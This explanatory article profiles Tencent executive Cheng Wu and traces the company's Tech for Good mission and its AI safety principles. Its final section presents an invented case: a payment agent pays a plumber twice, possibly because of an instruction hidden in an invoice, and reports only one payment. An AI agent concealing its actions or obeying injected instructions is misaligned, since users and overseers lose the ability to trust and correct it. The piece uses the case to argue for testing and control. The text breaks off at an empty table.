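# Cheng Wu and Tencent's "Tech for Good"

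## Who is Cheng Wu, and what has he said about responsible technology?

Tencent is an internet and technology company in Shenzhen, China, founded in 1998 and listed in Hong Kong since 2004. More than a billion people use its messaging and social platforms, according to its social value report, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025* (2025). It also sells games, digital content, payments, advertising and cloud computing. Tech for Good (科技向善) is Tencent's principle that people should develop and use technology for good ends and guard against its misuse. This definition comes from *Tech for Good*, a short statement by Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy research body.

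Cheng Wu (程武) was a Tencent vice president until mid-2022 and worked in culture and entertainment (film, comics and online fiction). He did not found Tech for Good. CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a biography from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, credits Jason Si, the head of the Tencent Research Institute, with starting the project. When Tencent's *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019) made the phrase part of the company's mission in November 2019, Cheng was promoting Neo-Culture Creativity (新文创), a strategy for stories and cultural symbols. His known speeches and writings are about that strategy, but they bear on responsible technology because in them he makes a case for what digital technology is good for.

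### A career in film, comics and online fiction

His surname is Cheng, though English-language sources do not always make this clear. Stock exchange filings and the Chinese business press call him Cheng Wu. In a press release, Tencent (2018) reversed the order to Wu Cheng, then called him "Wu" in some sentences and "Cheng" in others. Another speaker that day, Wu Wenhui, did have the surname Wu. Foreign audiences usually know him as Edward Cheng. The International Council for Philosophy and Human Sciences (CIPSH, 2020), an academic body that works in partnership with UNESCO, called him "Edward Wu Cheng".

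Cheng Wu studied physics at Tsinghua University and later took an executive MBA at Washington University, according to the biography that accompanies his January 2021 essay, *Using Technology and Culture to Create New Hope*. He joined Tencent in 2009 and rose to vice president and chief executive of Tencent Pictures, the company's film arm. In *Two Tencent Vice Presidents Step Down* (2022), written for the news outlet Caixin, Ding reports that in August 2018 Cheng took charge of China Literature's purchase of New Classics Media, a Beijing production house. China Literature, an online fiction company that Tencent controls, was buying it to turn its own novels into films and series.

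In April 2020 Cheng became chief executive of China Literature, when a group of Tencent executives replaced the founding managers for commercial reasons. Caixin Global's *China Literature Replaces Founding Managers With Team of Tencent Executives* (2020) reports that the company's revenue from licensing and adapting its stories had more than tripled to 3.33 billion yuan in the second half of 2019, while the rest of its revenue grew by 5% to 2.05 billion. A film executive told Caixin that the founders were less comfortable with this newer business, while a source at Tencent credited Cheng with a hit 2019 television series adapted from a China Literature novel.

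Cheng Wu's vice presidency ended in mid-2022, while Tencent was cutting costs after its first-quarter net profit fell by 51%. Accounts differ on which other posts he kept. Ding lists him as still chief executive of Tencent Pictures, chairman of Tencent Animation and Comics, and a non-executive director of Maoyan, a cinema ticketing platform. Lv, in *Two Tencent VPs Are Demoted as Chinese Internet Giant Streamlines Core Management* (2022), reports for Yicai on the same day that he kept his role at China Literature and gave up his other key posts, which had included running Tencent's public relations. A filing from the following year slightly supports Lv's account, since Hou Xiaonan was head of Tencent Animation and Comics by then, though Cheng Wu may still have been its chairman.

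In that filing, *Resignation of Executive Director and Change of Chief Executive Officer* (2023), China Literature announced that Cheng would step down as director and chief executive on 10 May 2023. The company attributed his departure to a change in his "personal life plan", reported no disagreement with the board, and kept him on as a consultant. Hou succeeded him. China Literature's *年度報告2024* (2025) does not list Cheng among the directors, and a search found no later post elsewhere.

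### Neo-Culture Creativity

Cheng presented the strategy at a Tencent conference in Beijing in April 2018, although Forbes China's *2021 Tengyun Summit has come to a successful conclusion* (2021) dates his first use of the idea to March. The strategy replaced a six-year-old one called "pan-entertainment". Both are based on what the Chinese entertainment business calls an IP (from "intellectual property"), which is a story, character or symbol that a company can carry from a novel into a comic, series, film and game.

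According to Tencent, Cheng said the company would take a more systematic view of the value in an IP and change how it creates IPs by drawing on a wider range of partners and cultural sources. RADII's *Tencent Eyes Entertainment Expansion with “Neo-Culture Creativity” Strategy* (2018), an independent report of the same speech, describes this value as specifically cultural. Cheng then set out five points: new standards that weigh culture alongside industry, new communities that include more cultural institutions, richer digital experiences, attention to cutting-edge technology, and patience. He was most direct about patience, arguing that culture takes time and that even one good work needs many years.

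This is a production strategy, and Tencent's own definition includes "higher efficiency" in making digital culture. The ethical part is the demand that films and series have cultural value as well as make money. None of the five headings concerns how a product affects its users' time, money or health. Parental controls did come up at the conference, but Li Gao, a vice president of Tencent Games, presented them rather than Cheng Wu.

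The strategy also won support from scholars, including praise from CIPSH, which has worked with Tencent. In July 2020 the two signed an agreement under which CIPSH would set up a research group on Neo-Culture Creativity, with Tencent's own work as its first subject. Tencent had already backed the World Humanities Conference that CIPSH co-sponsored in Liège in 2017, where Cheng spoke at the opening. The magazine that published his 2021 essay, Humanities, Arts and Society, shares its name with a CIPSH programme. CIPSH's praise is good evidence that academics found the strategy interesting, but these ties mean it is worth very little as an independent check on the strategy's effects.

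### Dunhuang: using technology to renew a tradition

In November 2018, Cheng spoke on stage with Wang Xudong at the Tengyun Summit, Tencent's yearly meeting for the internet industry and academics. They discussed Dunhuang, an old Silk Road town in northwest China famous for the Buddhist murals in its Mogao Caves. Wang was director of the Dunhuang Academy, which looks after the caves. *Tencent summit explores the blending of cultural tradition and technology* (Liu, 2018) reports Cheng's argument that the purpose of digital preservation is to let traditional culture "bloom again in the digital era", not to save it. Digital technology can represent a tradition and also be a way to create new culture.

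The argument is roughly that digital technology can help people create new versions of an old culture as well as preserve it. A scan keeps a record of a mural, but a tradition stays alive when people retell its stories and add to them. Digital platforms can show the murals to millions of people who will never visit, and give them simple tools for making something of their own.

Cheng's example in 2018 was the "digital providers" plan, which the Academy and Tencent had begun that June. The "providers" were the Buddhist patrons of Dunhuang's history. Users watched short videos about these patrons and received a witty piece of advice, inspired by a mural and put into a modern setting and modern language. The interactive part drew more than two million users within two hours. Cheng and Wang also predicted that within twenty years people would be able to see the whole of Dunhuang, and help to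 develop its culture, without leaving home.

The fuller example is the Mogao Caves Cloud Museum, which Tencent and the Academy launched during the COVID-19 pandemic as a mini program, a small application that runs inside Tencent's WeChat and QQ. Cheng describes two main features. An electronic calendar sends each user a digitised mural every day with its Buddhist fable. Dunhuang Animation lets users pick a story with characters from the cave paintings, record the voices themselves or with family and friends, and share the result. Cheng recorded one of the stories, a fable about good and evil whose moral is to be kind and open to good advice.

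He said the museum had received more than 21 million visits. Some of these were repeat visits. In July 2020, CIPSH reported 12 million visits by 3.5 million users in two months, or about 3.4 visits each, for what appears to be the same program under a slightly different English name. If that ratio held, 21 million visits would mean about six million people. That is still an enormous audience for Buddhist wall painting, and it strongly supports the claim that technology can widen access to a tradition.

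The total number of visits is weaker support for the claim about renewal, because it includes visits that may have lasted only ten seconds. Better evidence would be how many users recorded a story and whether any of them went on to do something further with the material, but Cheng gives no figures for either. The voice recordings are at least relevant, since a user who performs a fable with a grandparent has done more than look at a picture.

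### Honor of Kings and its historians

Cheng also addressed the harder case of games. *Honor of Kings* is a Tencent mobile game in which teams of five fight each other, with many characters named after figures from Chinese history and legend. In 2018 RADII put its monthly players at 160 million. In the 2021 essay, Cheng writes that the number of gamers in China had grown in ten years from 100 million to more than 600 million, and that Tencent's ambition is "to ensure that games bring positive influences to people's lives".

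His only evidence is a version of the game called "San Fen Zhi Di", released in July 2020 and based on the Three Kingdoms period of 220 to 280 AD. The developers invited a group of experts, including the historian Ge Jianxiong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who added material on the politics, livelihoods, geography, city planning and aesthetics of the time. Cheng writes that players liked the result and that traditional culture gained a mass following among the young. He connects this to the anthropologist Margaret Mead's point that in a fast-changing society the old have to learn from the young. (He calls this "post-figurative" culture, but Mead's word was "prefigurative". The slip is probably a translator's.) On this view, if young people spend their time in games, anyone who wants to pass a tradition on to them has to do it there.

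Cheng writes that the experts were there to make sure that "every detail in the game was accurate", but Ge, whom he quotes a few lines later, wanted a looser standard: "Games shall remain true to historical values, but not confined to historical facts." Ge thinks a game must entertain first, and he welcomes moderate invention. This is a reasonable position, but it means accuracy is no longer the measure of success, and someone has to judge whether a game is true to "historical values". Cheng does not say who would judge or what would count as failing.

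Some parents thought the game was failing. On 9 June 2021 the newspaper 海峡都市报 (2021) reported their worry that it would give children false ideas about real people. In the game, Jiang Ziya, a sage of the eleventh century BC, is the teacher of Wu Zetian, an empress who lived some seventeen centuries later. The reporter also found revealing costumes on the female characters, players who used the chat to look for romantic partners or someone to keep them financially, and prize draws in which a single "honour crystal" could cost hundreds or even thousands of yuan. Neither the reporter's observations and the parents' fears nor Cheng's account of happy players is backed by measurement. Both can be true of the same game, so one well-researched release is not enough to show whether the game as a whole does its players good.

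### Well-being as the goal

The day before that article appeared, Cheng gave his most general account of the purpose of Neo-Culture Creativity at the 2021 Tengyun Summit in Shanghai. *Tencent seeks to tell better stories about China* (He, 2021) quotes him as saying that its content should grow out of traditional culture, develop Chinese IPs and "tell China stories well". Cheng also said it should stay open and let many people create together. According to Forbes China, he named human well-being as both the starting point and the final goal, to which technology, services and creative works should all contribute.

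Well-being is a wider aim than cultural value, and it is the closest Cheng comes to the language of Tech for Good. It is also harder to prove. A museum program that reaches millions has plainly served culture, but showing that it has served well-being would require asking how its users are doing, and for a game that children play for hours the answer might be unwelcome. Cheng does not propose a way to find out in either report of the speech. The film establishment already shared his first aim. At the same summit, Ren Zhonglun, chairman of the Shanghai Film Association, called telling Chinese stories well the most fundamental guiding principle of Chinese film. Cheng therefore uses "good" to cover at least two things, what benefits the audience and what serves Chinese culture, and he writes as if they never conflict.

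### Benefit without a test for harm

Under the Tencent Research Institute's definition, a company should bring the benefits of new technology to most people and take responsibility for preventing its misuse in the company's products. Cheng's argument is about the benefits. His examples show that digital technology can renew interest in a tradition and that a game can include serious historical work, but he chose the examples and all of them are successes. He does not say how Tencent would notice that a product does harm, when it should change or withdraw the product, or who could force it to do so.

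The omission stands out because *Honor of Kings* had already drawn public complaints about addiction. In July 2017 Tencent limited playing time for younger users in response, and its shares closed down 4.1% in one day, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Plays Defense in Addiction Claims Over Blockbuster Game* (2017). Children of 12 and under could play for one hour a day. In *为了爱,为了梦想* ("For love, for dreams"), an open letter from that week, the game's producer, Li Min, admitted that the team had first wanted to protest that this was only a game, much like a comic, a film or a martial-arts novel. That comparison is close to Cheng's view of games as one cultural form among others. But Li was defending a limit on play, and Cheng didn't mention the need for one when he wrote about the same game three and a half years later.

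Tencent's senior vice president Ma Xiaoyi (Steven Ma) did speak about limits. In November 2018, less than three weeks before Cheng's conversation about Dunhuang, he promised to disregard game revenue when protecting minors, according to TechNode's *Tencent executive says it will protect minors who play its games* (2018). He added that minors brought in only a small part of that revenue, so the promise would cost Tencent less. By then the company was using real-name checks and facial recognition to enforce time limits. A year later, in Tencent's *Dedication in Protecting Teenagers is Endless* (2019), Ma reported that the upgraded system covered almost all the company's mobile games, and named spending controls and age limits as further priorities.

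Leaving the subject out undermines Cheng's argument, because he chose a game as his example and set the aim of ensuring a good influence, which nobody can do without looking for bad influences too. In fairness, a division of labour explains the omission. Ma was responsible for games and Cheng for film and fiction, and Cheng was writing an essay rather than a safety report, for a humanities magazine in the middle of a pandemic.

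He mentions neither Tech for Good nor artificial intelligence in the 2021 essay, which appeared fourteen months after Tencent had added Tech for Good to its mission. Timing may explain the omission of AI. China Literature introduced its own language model for novelists in 2023, the year he left, and by that December AI had translated 21 of the 100 best-selling works on its overseas site, according to the company's *年度報告2023*. The omission of Tech for Good is harder to explain by timing. Searches of Chinese sources for 程武 with 科技向善 (Tech for Good) and with 未成年人保护 (the protection of minors) found no statement by him on either subject. He may well have made one, since he spoke often and was for a time responsible for Tencent's public relations.

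## Where did Tech for Good come from, and what does it ask of Tencent?

Jason Si (司晓) started Tech for Good as a research project. Three of Tencent's founders, Charles Chen (陈一丹), Tony Zhang (张志东) and Pony Ma (马化腾), then promoted it. Ma was also chairman and chief executive, so he could make it company policy.

### The first two years

The Tencent Research Institute dates the project from 2017. The earliest document that supports this is Tencent's social responsibility report for 2017, where Chen put "Tech for Good" in the title of his letter to readers. He described a staff award for socially responsible projects, which Tencent had set up in April 2017, as the first call for Tech for Good. But he wrote the letter in about the spring of 2018, almost a year after the award began, and the report's own description of the award doesn't use the phrase. Chen may have been applying a new slogan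 to an older scheme.

Some Chinese accounts give January 2018 as the start, though searches found no page that confirms it. The public row over *Honor of Kings* in July 2017 falls between the two dates, so it is unclear whether Tencent had the idea before those complaints or in response to them.

Chen certainly had such complaints in mind, and he was franker about them than Cheng was anywhere in his 2021 essay. He argued that technology had become more than a tool, so the rules governing it mattered more. He named two problems: the conflict between protecting privacy and using people's data to improve a service, and addiction to games and other products. He thought new technology could solve some of these problems, while others needed "better top-level design", a Chinese policy term for planning from above.

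The award was less consistent. It went to 30 projects in its first year, and some of them reduced harm, including a parental control platform for games, a WeChat tool for checking rumours and a campaign to remove material about suicide and self-harm. Others raised money for charity by getting people to use Tencent's products more. In one, users earned a "little sun" for viewing twenty web pages in a day, and the company made a donation once they had collected enough. That may be good for the charity, but rewarding people for browsing more conflicts with the company's concern about them spending too long online.

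Si's part is harder to document than Chen's. The evidence for it is CUHK Law's biography of him, though no source found disputes it. An earlier biography from Stanford Law School lists him as both Tencent's Director of Public Policy and dean of the institute. Someone in those posts is well placed to take an idea to officials and academics, but neither biography describes him as running a product.

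### "Product ability" and the two halves of the definition

Tony Zhang connected the idea with products. The institute's page opens with his claim that Tech for Good "is product ability" but gives no argument for it. He probably meant that doing good takes skill in designing products as well as the right moral attitude. A team may sincerely want to keep children from playing games all night and still fail, because a child can log in with a parent's account. Someone has to notice the problem and build a check that works without driving away adults.

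Calling Tech for Good an ability makes responsibility part of a product team's ordinary work, so the company can't leave it all to its charity department. But it offers no guidance when a harm isn't caused by a lack of skill. A team may know exactly how to make a game less absorbing and decide not to because the game would earn less.

The institute's definition has two parts, spreading benefits and preventing misuse. A company that earns money from its users can usually accept the first easily, since more people benefiting often means more customers. Preventing misuse can cost it money. The second part is also narrower than it looks, because "misuse" suggests that somebody is using a product wrongly. That describes a fraudster on WeChat, but a teenager who watches videos until three in the morning may be using the service just as its designers intended. Ma later described the duty more broadly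 in a May 2019 speech, saying that technology should solve the problems its own development creates, which would include the teenager's case.

The institute's role was to study and persuade. Its listed activities are talks with influential people, surveys, an annual forum, research on user behaviour and social impact, case studies and an award called WeInnovate. Accounts of the project also mention a book called *科技向善*, a white paper and a 2019 report on technology ethics. Searches found no publisher's or institute page for any of the three, so their authors, their arguments and any contribution by Cheng remain unconfirmed.

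### How the slogan became the mission

Ma took the idea to the government before he put it in Tencent's mission. In March 2019, as a deputy to China's national legislature, he submitted a proposal on technology ethics with Tech for Good in its title. The news site Huanqiu summarised it in *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* (2019). Ma asked the state to write ethical guidelines for new technologies and to support ethics reviews, self-regulatory bodies and industry standards. He also wanted faster work on data and AI law, and more public education about ethics.

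On 6 May, at a national summit on digital development, Ma said he hoped Tech for Good would become part of Tencent's vision and mission. He expressed the same hope in Tencent's social responsibility report for 2018, where he wrote that people should use technology well, avoid abusing it and put an end to malicious uses. But the senior executive Lau (2019) already called Tech for Good the company's mission statement in *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people*, an article about "AI for Good" (the same principle applied to AI) published on the day of Ma's speech.

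Tencent adopted "Value for Users, Tech for Good" (用户为本，科技向善) as its new mission and vision on 11 November 2019, its 21st anniversary. It reasoned that technology is powerful and changes quickly but is still a tool, so using it for good is "a conscious choice". This differs from Chen's view that technology had become more than a tool. Most of the blame for harm falls on whoever uses technology if it is only a tool, but more falls on its designers if it also shapes how people behave.

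Tencent gave six main examples of its commitment, all of them older than the mission:

- its charitable foundation, set up in 2007
- a missing-person search and donation platform, launched after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake
- 99 Giving Day, a yearly online fundraising event
- the parental platform for games
- AI that helps to find lost and abducted children
- Miying, an AI system that helps doctors to read medical images

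Only the parental platform limits how people use a Tencent product. The others offer benefits, some of them considerable. More than 100 leading hospitals were using Miying by October 2018, and it had flagged 150,000 high-risk cases, according to the company's report for that year. Tencent does not say how many of those patients turned out to be ill.

### What the mission requires

Tencent (2020) printed a short official explanation of the Chinese mission in its social responsibility report for 2019, and the company was still using it word for word in 2025. In it, Tencent tells staff to be guided by user value in everything and to build social responsibility into products and services. Its wider aims are to promote technological innovation, pass on culture, help industries upgrade and support the sustainable development of society. Cheng's cultural work fits easily under passing on culture.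 But the explanation leaves out misuse, which is half of the institute's definition.

The mission also has no rule for cases where its aims conflict. User value is listed first, but the mission doesn't define whether that means what a user wants tonight or what is good for that user over a year, and the two can differ. It also leaves out revenue, which is the most likely reason for a team to delay a change that would help its users.

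The same report shows that Tencent can write strict rules when it wants to. Its code of conduct sets a "high-voltage line" for the most serious violations, and the company fires anyone who crosses it and never rehires them. In the first three quarters of 2019, its investigators handled more than 40 such cases, and over 60 people lost their jobs. Tencent also says it assesses privacy risks before launching a new product, under the motto "Tech for Good, data within limits".

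The main instrument for Tech for Good as a whole in 2019 was another award. Nearly 200 teams applied and seven won, including 99 Giving Day, an AI sign-language project and a scheme for protecting the Great Wall. One winner, the Guardian Plan, does tackle misuse, but only fraud by criminals. An award can encourage a team that already wants to do good, but a team whose profitable product does harm doesn't have to apply.

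### A product decision

The clearest example of a changed product is a small one, the "cooling-off" prompt that Tencent introduced for donors on its charity platform on 99 Giving Day in September 2018. It reminds people to look again at the project information before they give, so that they decide on reflection. In the report for 2018, Chen describes the prompt as part of "rational" charity and says the same rationality led Tencent to recognise technology's dangers and campaign for Tech for Good.

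This is what "product ability" should look like. The designers saw that making donations quick could lead people to give carelessly, so they added a pause, presumably accepting that some donors would drop out. Chen does not report how many did, or whether donors chose better projects afterwards. The pause also put fairly little revenue at risk, since a lost donation does not hurt Tencent's sales as a lost hour in a game might.

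Tencent was stricter about games, saying in its November 2019 statement that any game that failed to integrate its system against excessive play would cease operation. The system itself, however, dates from 2017. Later changes include a "care mode" for older users in QQ and Tencent News, which a promotional article on Huanqiu presents as the mission in practice. These decisions fit the principle, but the record does not show that Tencent made any of them because of the new mission.

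### Sustainable Social Value

In April 2021 Tencent gave the idea a budget and a department. Ma and other senior managers told staff that "sustainable social value innovation" was now part of the company's core strategy, alongside its consumer and industrial internet businesses. According to Tencent's release of 19 April 2021, the company would upgrade its charity platform and social responsibility department into a Sustainable Social Value (SSV) unit, led by Chen Juhong (陈菊红), a vice president who had run Tencent News. Tencent initially committed 50 billion yuan, or $7.66 billion by the conversion in Shine's *Tencent's big social welfare bid*.

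According to the release, the strategy is a way to carry out the Tech for Good mission. Projects start in a group of internal laboratories and become separate studios once they mature. The unit does not use the usual business targets, and its projects do not have to earn a return. Tencent's managers still want the projects to eventually sustain themselves, because they think such work can't grow large on donations alone.

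The unit started with eight fields: basic science; education; rural revitalisation; carbon neutrality; food, energy and water; public emergencies; technology for elderly care; and digital tools for charities. All are worthwhile, but none addresses harm from Tencent's own products. The strategy therefore put money and staff into the first half of the definition and left the second half to the product teams. In its social responsibility report for 2020, Tencent (2021) did insist that social value was not one unit's job and that every employee had a duty to act on it, but a duty shared by all employees is hard to enforce against any individual.

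That summer, Si (2021) offered a theory for the new strategy in a magazine under the State Council's Development Research Center. He treated Tech for Good as another name for "digital social innovation", in which innovators, users and communities use digital technology to meet social needs. He admitted that this seems to conflict with maximising profit, but argued that a company should consider its effects on others when making decisions, and that doing so would give it a lasting competitive advantage.

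Economists call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A firm usually takes the costs into account when a tax, a lawsuit or a regulator makes it pay them. The only reason Si gives for Tencent to do so voluntarily is the hope of a long-term advantage. That hope may be enough to justify carbon-free data centres, which can save money, but it is a weaker incentive when the feature that causes the harm also brings in revenue.

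By then the phrase had also entered national politics. Si quotes a May 2021 speech in which Xi Jinping called for a culture of "科技向善", the same four characters as Tencent's slogan. It was becoming hard to tell how far the company was following its own principle and how far the government's.

In *Technology for Good?*, Li and Zhang (2025) draw on documents and expert interviews to study Tencent's social responsibility work, including the new unit, and interpret it as adaptation to increasingly strict regulation. Tencent's own statements give this reading some support. Ma's letter promised to keep responding to "the needs of the country and the times", and the release describes the unit's fields as major issues in China's new pattern of development. But Chen was already writing about Tech for Good in 2018, and the charity platform goes back to the 2008 earthquake. Regulation probably explains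 the size and timing of the 2021 commitment better than it explains where the idea came from.

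## What do Tencent's principles say about the risks of AI?

Seng Yee Lau applied Tech for Good to AI in a speech at the AI Everything Summit in Dubai, which opened on 30 April 2019. He called the idea "AI for Good" and also spoke of "Responsible AI". He argued that AI is too unpredictable for anyone to treat as neutral, so people have to keep thinking about its effects and step in. He therefore called "artificial" the pivotal word in "artificial intelligence".

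The two dangers Lau named were unintended consequences and a wider gap between people who have the technology and people who don't. Most of the speech was about benefits, such as a system that he said located bowel polyps with 96.93% accuracy, and a tutoring service that drew 40% of its users from smaller cities. He didn't say who at Tencent would intervene, or what would prompt them to.

### The four principles

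Tencent already had something more detailed. Zhang (2018), in *Business leaders have their say on AI*, reports that Pony Ma put four questions to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that September: would AI be known, controlled, available and reliable? According to Xu (2018), in *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*, Ma also said that traditional security methods would have to change. Jason Si turned the four questions into English principles and named them ARCC, pronounced "ark", because he thought AI needed an ethical version of Noah's. The Tencent Research Institute sets out what each one requires:

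- **Available (可用):** AI should benefit as many people as possible and respect their rights. Developers should look for bias in data and algorithms and remove it.
- **Reliable (可靠):** Developers should test systems rigorously, secure them against cyberattacks and protect privacy.
- **Comprehensible (可知):** Users should learn what a system is for and where its limits lie. They should be able to challenge its decisions and get relief if it harms them.
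- **Controllable (可控):** Humans should keep effective control and set boundaries on where AI is used. Any future AGI or ASI (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general) should serve humanity's interests.

The last principle covers loss of control, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and that people cannot correct or stop it. The institute invokes the precautionary principle, which usually means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. But it also asks that benefits substantially outweigh "the controllable risks". Read literally, that phrase leaves out uncontrollable risks, which matter most for this principle. The wording may just be a clumsy translation.

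The World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), an essay that presents Ma's framework as a foundation for governing AI "in China and beyond", takes a more relaxed view of the risks. It says humans should "always" be in charge, but that worries about extinction should not hold back new technology. It calls for precautions against "foreseeable risks". That rule is sensible for self-driving cars but works less well for loss of control, which is dangerous partly because developers may not foresee it.

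Both texts treat principles as insufficient on their own and describe a spectrum from self-regulation through binding standards to criminal and international law.

Tencent was warier of regulation in its 2020 AI white paper, at least on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* quotes the company calling them "a highly creative and groundbreaking technology" and urging regulators to "be prudent". Tencent now labels AI-generated content and puts prominent warnings on material it suspects is fake. But China has since made labelling compulsory, so this doesn't show that Tencent has changed its mind.

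### What Tencent says now

In his letter for the July 2026 social value report, Ma writes that "people first, AI for Good" (以人为本，AI向善) is how Tencent will carry out its mission in the age of AI. He believes the world is in a window before AGI arrives. He calls safety "invisible infrastructure" and compares it to the guardrails and signs on a road. He mentions hidden risks in bias, algorithms or misuse, but not the risk of a system that acts against its instructions.

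Elsewhere in the report, Tencent accepts that AI is not good by nature and that developers bear the first responsibility for making it good. This goes further than the company's 2019 statement, which treated technology as a tool that people can choose to use well.

The current rules are the five Responsible AI Principles in Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), published in April. They commit the company to:

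1. keep AI in the service of humanity
2. manage risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and prevent misuse
3. identify and respond to risks from research through to operation, with "safety red lines"
4. tell users what AI can and cannot do
5. work with the rest of the industry on standards

The new list is more practical because it describes processes that a company can run. But it omits the old list's demand for effective human control, its boundary on where AI may be used and its clause about AGI and ASI. The "red lines" are the nearest replacement, but Tencent does not say what they are.

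Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, played down AGI at Davos in January 2026. According to Tencent Cloud (2026), he said that people tend to imagine "one big super system", but that there are many types of models for different purposes and customers want to choose among them. This is a fair description of the market, and it suits a company that sells access to many models. But it has little bearing on risk, because even an ordinary model can do damage if it has access to someone's bank account.

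Tencent's public events have concentrated on AI's effects on society. Tencent's *S Summit 2025* (2025), an account of its December conference on sustainable social value, warns that AI "used poorly" could widen social gaps and says that trust grows from transparency, governance and ethics. Its examples are useful inventions, including AI-enabled prosthetics and a system for preventing lightning damage. HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026) describes an event that the faculty held with the Tencent Research Institute in May 2026. Si gave a keynote on individual experience and organisational change, and other sessions covered employment, truth and medicine. Neither account mentions loss of control over AI.

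### Which risks get concrete measures

Tencent's most specific measures address misuse. Besides labelling, it has a separate complaints queue for AI face-swapping on WeChat's video service, and an anti-fraud assistant that had served more than 100 million users by March 2026. A security gateway blocks attacks on AI models, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. Tencent has also restricted its family location tracker to people under 22 or over 55, with identity and face checks, because it saw that others might abuse the tracker.

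Tencent describes a full process for handling errors and bias but reports few results. Technical, security, operations and legal staff review a model together before launch. After launch, the company uses automated monitoring and manual sampling to track accuracy, stability and fairness. It also uses verification steps to catch hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

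Tencent does publish some figures for narrow systems. It says DeepGEM, a model that predicts gene mutations from images of lung cancer tissue, is 78% to 99% accurate. At the low end, the model is wrong more than one time in five, which a doctor would want to know. A comparable figure for Hunyuan, Tencent's family of general-purpose models, would be just as useful.

The company's president, Martin Lau (刘炽平), makes the best argument in the July report about this kind of risk. He writes that a badly designed charity project does limited damage, but an AI system on a large platform repeats the same mistake quickly and widely. He proposes involving the people affected in defining the problem and leaving humans to decide what matters more. Tencent applies his argument mainly to social projects, though it fits the company's commercial products at least as well.

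Tencent's spending focuses on social effects. According to Tencent (2026), projects connected with its Sustainable Social Value unit cost 15.7 billion yuan over five years, though much of that was unrelated to AI. The July report describes AI tools for deaf and blind users and a customer service programme for older people, both of which address exclusion. The programme, which includes a helpline, had given help more than 32 million times by the end of 2025. On employment, Tencent mostly offers research and discussion, plus some training and job-finding services, while its own coding assistant helps write more than half of the company's new code.

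Tencent's principles give the least attention to the risk of losing control of AI. Tencent says it uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training on examples and on rewards) to align models with human values. It has also opened an AI Agent Security Centre for agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by using other software. The centre covers risks in how agents access data, use tools and hold longer conversations. Tencent has published guidance on agent security with a Chinese government research academy.

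This work is relevant, and limits on an agent's tools could restrain an agent that goes wrong by itself. But most of the threats Tencent names, such as attackers and data leaks, come from outside. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a discussion of protecting people from an AI system can easily shift to protecting the system from attackers.

### Commitments and outside assessments

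Tencent was one of the first companies to sign the AI Security Commitment of China's AI industry alliance. By its own account, it pledged to build safety into research and applications, giving priority to evaluation benchmarks, supply chains and application testing. It also helped to draft two security testing standards for the World Digital Technology Academy, and two of its staff contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. Tencent Cloud is certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers a company's management system and does not show that a particular model behaves well.

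The main international pledge for developers of the most advanced AI is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Tencent was not among the 16 original signatories, though the Chinese developer Zhipu was. Signatories promised to publish a frontier safety framework setting out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for, what level is too high and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The AI safety sections of Tencent's two 2026 reports, the company's main statements on the subject, mention no such framework and give no safety scores for Hunyuan. Technical papers on individual models may contain some results.

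A safety framework would not settle the matter either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A developer that copied the best practice of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

Tencent is missing from the best-known ranking of AI companies' safety, so it has no grade, good or bad. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, graded eight companies in December 2025. Fortune (2025) lists all eight, which include the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba but not Tencent. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, doesn't list Tencent on its scorecard either.

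The other companies' grades suggest the standard is low. No company got more than a C- for existential safety, the category that includes loss of control. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they came near their red lines. So Tencent discloses less than the leading American companies, but they haven't solved the problem either.

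Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, does similar work. In 2025 it began publishing tests of models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only four models scored above 80 on MASK, a test of honesty, while 30% scored below 50. These figures are for the whole group and don't show Tencent's own results. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may mislead people about what it has done and what it intends. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, records a second version of the monitoring platform in July 2026.

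### An illustrative case: the agent that pays twice

Ma's letter gives a practical reason to care about honesty. He expects the mini programs inside WeChat to become agents, and every user to be able to raise agents that have personality and memory and can provide services. WeChat is also one of China's main ways to pay.

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to pay a plumber 800 yuan. The first payment seems to fail, so the agent sends another. Both go through, but the agent reports only one.

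This could have several causes. If the plumber hid an instruction in the invoice telling the agent to pay twice and keep quiet, it is misuse. If the agent misread the payment record, it is an error. If the agent left out the second payment because training taught it that users reward tidy reports, it is a small case of loss of control, since the agent has an aim nobody intended and the user can't correct what it conceals. All three look the same on the user's phone, so asking the agent what happened is not a reliable check.

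"Controllable" would first require tests that compare the agent's reports with the actual payment records, over many tasks in which something goes wrong. Suppose Tencent wanted to be 95% confident that the agent misreports fewer than one payment in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 independent tests without a single false report. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no false report in *n* tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about that number when *p* is 0.0001. Even then, a rate just under the limit would mean nearly 100 false reports for every million payments.

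Tencent would also need to set the acceptable rate before it saw the results, and give someone the authority to block a release. Finally, people would need a way to stop the agent even if it doesn't follow instructions, such as a spending limit that the payment system enforces and a switch that cuts off the agent's access to money.

| What control would require | What Tencent describes in its 2026 reports |
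|---|---|
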